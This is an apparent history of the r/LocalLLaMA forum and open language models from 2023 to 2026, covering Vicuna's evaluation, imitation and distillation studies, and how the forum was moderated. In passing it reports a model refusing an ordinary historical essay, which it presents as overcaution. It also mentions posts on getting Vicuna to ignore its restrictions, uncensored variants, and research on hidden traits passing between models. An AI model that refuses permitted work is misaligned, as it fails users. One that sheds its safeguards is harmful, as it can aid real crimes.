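LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities, announced Vicuna-13B, the most popular of these models, on 30 March. They trained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. These contained real users' requests, often with follow-up questions, whereas each Alpaca example was a single exchange. LMSYS also raised the maximum length of a training example from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. Training cost about $300.

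The announcement's main claim was that Vicuna reached "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, the researchers wrote 80 questions, had GPT-4 score two models' answers to each from 1 to 10, and added up the scores.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's total of 638 was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But Vicuna's total varied between 638 and 704 depending on the opponent, although the questions were the same. Weak models also score high on this scale. LLaMA-13B, the base model that had given ed2mXeno so much trouble, scored 74% of Vicuna's total, which LMSYS converted into 68% of ChatGPT's quality.

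LMSYS itself called the evaluation "non-scientific", and later work identified specific problems. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) reported that the order of the answers could decide the result. With ChatGPT as the judge, choosing the order could make Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), co-written by members of the Vicuna team, found that model judges also favoured longer answers and were poor at grading mathematics. It still defended the method as a measure of human preference, since GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The "90%" figure did not distinguish between preference and accuracy.

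### How the forum received the new models

LMSYS released Vicuna's weights on 3 April as differences from LLaMA's weights. The forum post announcing the release scored 105 and linked to a complete 4-bit version on an anonymous account, which users could run without a separate copy of LLaMA. Two days later, a member found that the official web demo summarized a long Reddit post correctly, while their local copy made up a different subject. The main cause was punctuation in the pasted text, so the problem was probably how the member had entered the text rather than the model.

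On 7 April, Civil_Collection7267 shared the most detailed early comparison in a post with a score of 188. This member gave the same prompts to Vicuna, gpt4-x-alpaca, plain LLaMA-13B and an early model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project that collected human-written conversations. The member judged all three fine-tuned models very good and wrote that LLaMA "pales in comparison". When asked for an essay on how malicious leaders could use starvation, LLaMA repeated nearly the same sentence a dozen times, while Vicuna and gpt4-x-alpaca wrote orderly essays.

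The answers preserved by Hugging Face also contain fabrications stated as fact. gpt4-x-alpaca described an Egyptian sarcophagus whose lid showed a spaceship with a human pilot, and it misdescribed the plot of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It also claimed to be sentient. Vicuna replied that it was a language model without feelings, and LLaMA wrote about how much it loved its parents. None of these replies is evidence about the model's inner life, because each follows from the kind of text its developers had trained it on.

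The Open Assistant model refused to write the starvation essay, though starvation is an ordinary subject for historians. Civil_Collection7267 recommended gpt4-x-alpaca for most tasks because of such "restrictions" in the other two. Many members shared the complaint. A post on writing adult fiction with LLaMA scored 92, and one about getting Vicuna to ignore its restrictions scored 88. The ChatGPT conversations that people had shared included refusals, so models trained on those conversations refused similar requests.

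By May, developers were releasing "uncensored" variants that refused much less. Eric Hartford, who made several of the best known, defended them in *Uncensored Models* (2023). He argued that a program on someone's own computer should do what its owner asks, and that refusals got in the way of fiction and research and imposed one culture's values on everyone. He thought people who wanted restrictions could add them afterwards. But a model that no longer refuses to write a villain's dialogue may also help someone commit a real crime. Hartford held users responsible for what they did with the model, but that does little to protect anyone they might harm.

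### "We have no moat"

On 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. The memo argued that Google and OpenAI were losing their moats, or lasting advantages over competitors, to people who improved open models in weeks for about $100 a time. It listed the leak, llama.cpp, Alpaca, GPT4All and Vicuna as steps in that process, and gave LoRA much of the credit. The engineer thought Meta had gained most, because thousands of outsiders were improving its model for free. He wanted Google to work with them and publish more of its own models.

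The memo's case that the gap was closing relied heavily on LMSYS's chart, in which LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Bard 93%. It also cited Koala, a Berkeley model trained largely on shared ChatGPT conversations. Human raters had preferred Koala or had no preference in about half of its comparisons with ChatGPT.

Three weeks later Koala's creators published a much less optimistic study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 1.5B to 13B parameters, including LLaMA, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and the researchers said that they too had been impressed at first. But on tests with definite right answers, covering exam questions, programming and factual recall, the fine-tuned models showed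 little or no improvement over their base models.

The results for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, show the pattern. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

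Training on general conversations made both models worse at recalling facts. Gudibande and colleagues thought the models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style without the knowledge behind it. Crowd workers rarely checked the facts, so they gave high ratings for style. More data of this kind did not help, but a larger base model did. Imitation did work when the training examples closely matched the test, as the third row shows. The researchers concluded that open developers should focus on improving base models.

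This weakens the memo's claim about capability but leaves much of the rest intact. Cheap fine-tuning did turn LLaMA into something people could talk to, which was what many users wanted. But it could not cheaply supply the knowledge from pre-training, which Meta had paid for. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published a week before the imitation study, provided similar evidence. It fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people judged the resulting model's answers equal to GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The paper infers that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use.

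### What later work found

Training on another model's output, now usually called distillation, proved more powerful than the 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues suggested once the output included reasoning. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft trained *Orca* (2023), a 13B LLaMA model, on millions of step-by-step explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. It scored 49.7% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 23.3% for Vicuna-13B and 48.9% for ChatGPT. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning from the company's own large model. A 32B model fine-tuned on them solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, while the same base model reached only 47% when the company trained it by trial and error. The 32B base model was much stronger than LLaMA-7B, and the examples closely matched the tests, a condition under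 which Gudibande and colleagues had also seen gains.

A commenter in the 2023 LessWrong discussion worried that synthetic data would gradually replace human writing and "drift away from humanity". Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models degrade when each generation learns mainly from the output of the last, and that rare material disappears first. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping the original human data alongside the new output prevents this.

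A student model can also pick up unintended traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those lists. The second model came to favour owls too. The effect appeared when both models had the same base but generally not when their bases differed, so it is unlikely to have passed hidden traits from OpenAI's models to Alpaca or Vicuna. It could have passed traits between the many models built on LLaMA.

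## How fast the community grew and what it became, 2023 to 2026

### Measuring growth from posts

Judging by Reddit's post numbers, r/LocalLLaMA received nine posts in its first two and a half days. The archive on Hugging Face allows a better measurement for April. It lists one post at 03:35 on 2 April and another 21 by 20:25 the next day, or about 12 posts a day over 1.7 days.

The archive's online viewer appears to show 100 posts per page, which allows a rough estimate over longer periods. One page begins on 2 April and the next on 10 April. If each page does hold 100 posts, users again made about 12 posts a day. The match with the earlier rate makes the page size plausible but doesn't prove it.

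| Period | Basis | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|
| First two and a half days, March 2023 | Posts counted, dates estimated | 4 |
| 2 to 3 April 2023 | Posts counted | 12 |
| 10 to 15 April 2023 | Page starts, assuming 100 posts per page | 20 |
| Mid-May to early June 2023 | Page starts, same assumption | nearly 40 |
| 24 to 25 June 2025 | 58 posts counted in 12 hours | about 115 |

Posts per day thus rose roughly tenfold in the first three months and about threefold in the next two years. These figures are rough because they include posts that moderators later removed, and the archive may have missed others. The last figure covers only half a day, just after a period when members could not post, so some were catching up. Posts are also a poor guide to membership, because most people on a forum read far more than they write.

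### Guides, removed posts and a rival on Lemmy

Members soon had trouble keeping track of the instructions, and in late March 2023 one asked for a single thread collecting the guides. By 6 April the pinned install guide linked to two pages of a forum wiki, one with advice on prompts and settings and the other with a list of models to download, including LoRA files for languages other than English. There was still no obvious place to share training data. Sixhaunt, who was rewriting Alpaca's examples, asked where people usually shared such files and noted that the image-generation community already had places for this.

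The text is missing from nine of the 22 posts from 2 and 3 April, and four of those are missing their titles too. The archive seldom shows why. On 3 April a member called xtrafe posted "RoPE... does not work???", about LLaMA's method for tracking the order of tokens, but the text of the post is gone. Four hours later xtrafe asked, at greater length, why the model produced nonsense after 2,048 tokens and whether fine-tuning could raise the limit. That post stayed up and scored 41, the highest of the two days. Moderators may have disliked the first version, or Reddit's spam filter may have caught it.

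In June 2023 many Reddit forums closed temporarily to protest the company's plan to charge outside apps for access to its data from 1 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the city's forum went offline from 12 to 14 June, and that the charges threatened tools that volunteer moderators used to remove spam and hate speech. Morris (2023) quoted a tweet that called the loss of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, "absolutely horrible news".

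Around this time someone opened a replacement for r/LocalLLaMA on Lemmy, a network of forums that volunteers run on separate servers. The founder wanted to leave centralized Reddit anyway and mentioned the dispute only in passing. The founder planned to fill the new forum by copying or rewriting posts from the old one. One early visitor expected many people who ran their own models to want an alternative to Reddit, while another doubted that more than 20 would move. In February 2025 the Lemmy community's page, *LocalLLaMA*, showed 2,249 readers, with one user online. The Reddit forum was still much larger. Later in 2025 a Lemmy moderator replaced the community's logo, partly to end the association with r/LocalLLaMA.

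### The end of dependence on leaked weights

Until mid-2023, most of the models members ran were built on weights that Meta had not given them permission to use. Others could avoid those weights by repeating Meta's training, because Meta's paper had described the model's design and named its sources of text. In April 2023 a group led by the company Together published RedPajama, an open dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens modelled on LLaMA's training data. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, researchers at Berkeley, used it to train OpenLLaMA, and by June they had released versions with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They started from random weights, so their models contained none of Meta's, and they chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Software written for LLaMA could run OpenLLaMA with few changes.

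OpenLLaMA only partly replaced LLaMA, since its largest model was 13B and some members were already running LLaMA-30B and 65B. The first version also merged consecutive spaces into one, which made it a poor choice for writing Python, where indentation affects what the code does. Geng and Liu corrected this in a second version in July.

Meta solved most of the problem on 18 July 2023, when it released Llama 2 in sizes of 7B, 13B and 70B. The models were trained on 2 trillion tokens and had a context length of 4,096 tokens, twice that of the first LLaMA. Meta also released versions fine-tuned for chat. People still had to fill in a form to download the weights from Meta, but the licence allowed them to use the models commercially and pass on copies. The right to pass on copies probably mattered more to the forum than the right to make money, because members could now openly share quantized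 or fine-tuned models with people Meta had not approved.

The licence still required companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and it barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model. Llama 2 was therefore open-weight but not open source in the usual sense. Meta also held back a 34B version that it had trained. People with a single 24 GB card were left without a Llama 2 model of about the largest size they could comfortably run at 4 bits.

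### From Llama to Qwen and Gemma

By early 2024 the forum had become a source of news for people who worked in AI. On 21 March 2024 the newsletter AI News, which already covered 358 Twitter accounts and 21 servers on the chat service Discord, added Reddit to its daily summaries. Reddit's stock market listing that day prompted the addition, but the newsletter chose to start with r/LocalLLaMA. The issue, AI News' *Welcome /r/LocalLlama!* (2024), listed the forums for machine learning, OpenAI and Stable Diffusion as the next ones.

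The posts it summarized were a mix of news, technical work and jokes. A post about Cerebrum, a model built on the French company Mistral's Mixtral, scored 201. One hobbyist had tried to build a model whose weights could take only three values, which requires about 1.58 bits per weight. The files were the expected size, but the model did not learn. A meme about Microsoft destroying open-source AI had the highest score, 349.

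Some things members had hoped for in April 2023 were working by June 2025. A member called IngwiePhoenix had wanted a self-hosted version of Alexa or Siri that could control the house and add items to a shopping list. Two years later, FantasyMaster85 described one that ran on a used AMD graphics card with 32 GB of memory, bought for $300 to $500. When told that the living room was a little dark and the cats were hungry, it turned up the lights and fed the cats in under two seconds.

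The limit that had frustrated xtrafe had also risen. The most popular post in the half-day sample from June 2025, with a score of 890, announced Jan-nano-128k, a 4-billion-parameter model that Menlo Research had fine-tuned to handle up to 128,000 tokens. Menlo reported that it answered 83.2% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 78.2% for a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both models could use search tools, so the test mostly measured how well they looked things up rather than how much they knew.

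FantasyMaster85's measurements also help explain a later argument on the forum. On the AMD card, Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced 22 tokens per second, while Qwen3-30B-A3B produced 68, although the two models are almost the same size. Qwen3-32B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, which uses only a few blocks of weights for each token, selected by a small part of the model called the router. "A3B" means that about 3 billion parameters are active at a time. The model is faster because the computer has to read far less data per token, but all the weights still have to be stored.

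In 2026 members were debating whether the speed of mixture-of-experts models was worth the loss in quality. Verum Research's *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026), an analysis of posts from May, found that members thought dense 27B models were better than some mixtures with more than 100 billion parameters. Many members had graphics cards with 12 or 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits, the weights of a 27B model take up 13.5 GB, which leaves at most 2.5 GB on the larger card for scale factors and text. Owners of these cards had to use fewer bits or move part of the model into slower main memory. Moving part of the model slows a mixture of experts less because it uses fewer weights per token.

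Most of the 2026 discussion concerned models from Alibaba and Google. On 1 June a post listed by AI News Summary (2026) compared Qwen3.6-35B with Google's Gemma4-26B on an AMD gaming card. Eight days later, a roundup from AI News Summary (2026) reported that a member had raised the speed of Qwen3.6-27B from 19.4 to 38.1 tokens per second on one old AMD card by using idle processing power. Post titles show what people discussed, which may differ from what they ran every day. In August a thread asked members for their preferred models, hardware and uses, according to Daily News' *Reddit's r/LocalLLaMA Community Surveys Best Local LLMs for August 2026*. Verum Research found that Meta, whose model gave the forum its name, was by then losing goodwill there.

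### New moderators and half a million members

In June 2025 posting on the forum nearly stopped. On 24 June a member wondered why it had been so quiet, and a few hours later another posted a meme titled "All of our posts for the last week". On 25 June GTurkistane thanked a user called HOLUPREDICTIONS in a post titled "OMG i can finally post something here". GTurkistane wrote that all their earlier posts, including one that criticized the moderation, had disappeared into an approval queue. They also wrote that the old team had really been one person with several automated accounts, who also moderated most other forums about language models. This is one annoyed member's account, but the other two posts support the claim about missing posts, and the thanks suggest that HOLUPREDICTIONS had taken over.

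The forum later passed 500,000 members and opened a new Discord server, according to an undated TokenFeed article. A former moderator had deleted the previous server. If this was the moderator who left in June 2025, the new server opened after that departure. The new server was meant for members who wanted more technical discussion and fewer memes, and it had a bot for testing open models.

Another TokenFeed article, from around June 2026, gives the membership as about 300,000. The subreddit is unlikely to have lost 200,000 members. Reddit began replacing the member counts on forum pages with weekly visitor counts in September 2025, so the lower figure may be a count of visitors. The 500,000 figure is the better estimate of membership, but it is a minimum from an earlier date.

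### Slop, advertising and missing weights

The tools that members discussed also made it easy to flood the forum with text. By 2026 members were calling many of the forum's new posts "slop", the usual word for low-quality AI-generated material. Advertising was an older problem. On the morning of 25 June 2025, one account recommended the same memory calculator four times in nine minutes, and only three of the posts were removed. Advertisements for a LinkedIn post generator and a tool for collecting Airbnb listings, posted in the same half-day, scored 0 and 1.

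Around June 2026 the moderators set a minimum karma, the points users earn from others' votes, and tightened the rule on self-promotion. A program called Automod began removing posts that broke the rules immediately. TokenFeed reported that after a week members were flagging far fewer posts. AI-Radar's *A Cleaner Environment for On-Premise LLMs* noted that long-standing contributors and people who read the newest posts first noticed the change most. Fewer complaints suggest less spam, but the assessment was early and came from the moderators themselves. A karma minimum also keeps out honest beginners, and beginners with installation problems had written much of the forum's content in March 2023.

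Complaints continued in August, when Daily News' *Reddit Users Complain About Low-Quality AI Posts in r/LocalLLaMA Subreddit* described a post warning that technical discussion would quickly deteriorate without strict moderation. In another popular post, summarized in Daily News' *Community Reflection on r/LocalLLaMA's Shift from Niche Subreddit to Mainstream AI Hub*, a user asked newcomers to share projects they cared about, keep general political anger out of technical threads, and stop reopening arguments that nobody could settle, such as how much benchmarks can measure. But Daily News' *Reddit User Highlights r/LocalLLaMA as a Top Hub for Technical AI News* described a user who still praised the forum as a reliable source of technical news, in contrast to AI forums full of hype and fearmongering.

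Some members also wanted stricter rules for companies, which had been announcing supposedly open models and then delaying the weights or never releasing them. Daily News' *Proposed Reddit Rule to Tag AI Models Lacking Publicly Released Weights* reported a suggestion, made by July 2026, to label posts about such models "[no weights]" until people could download the weights.
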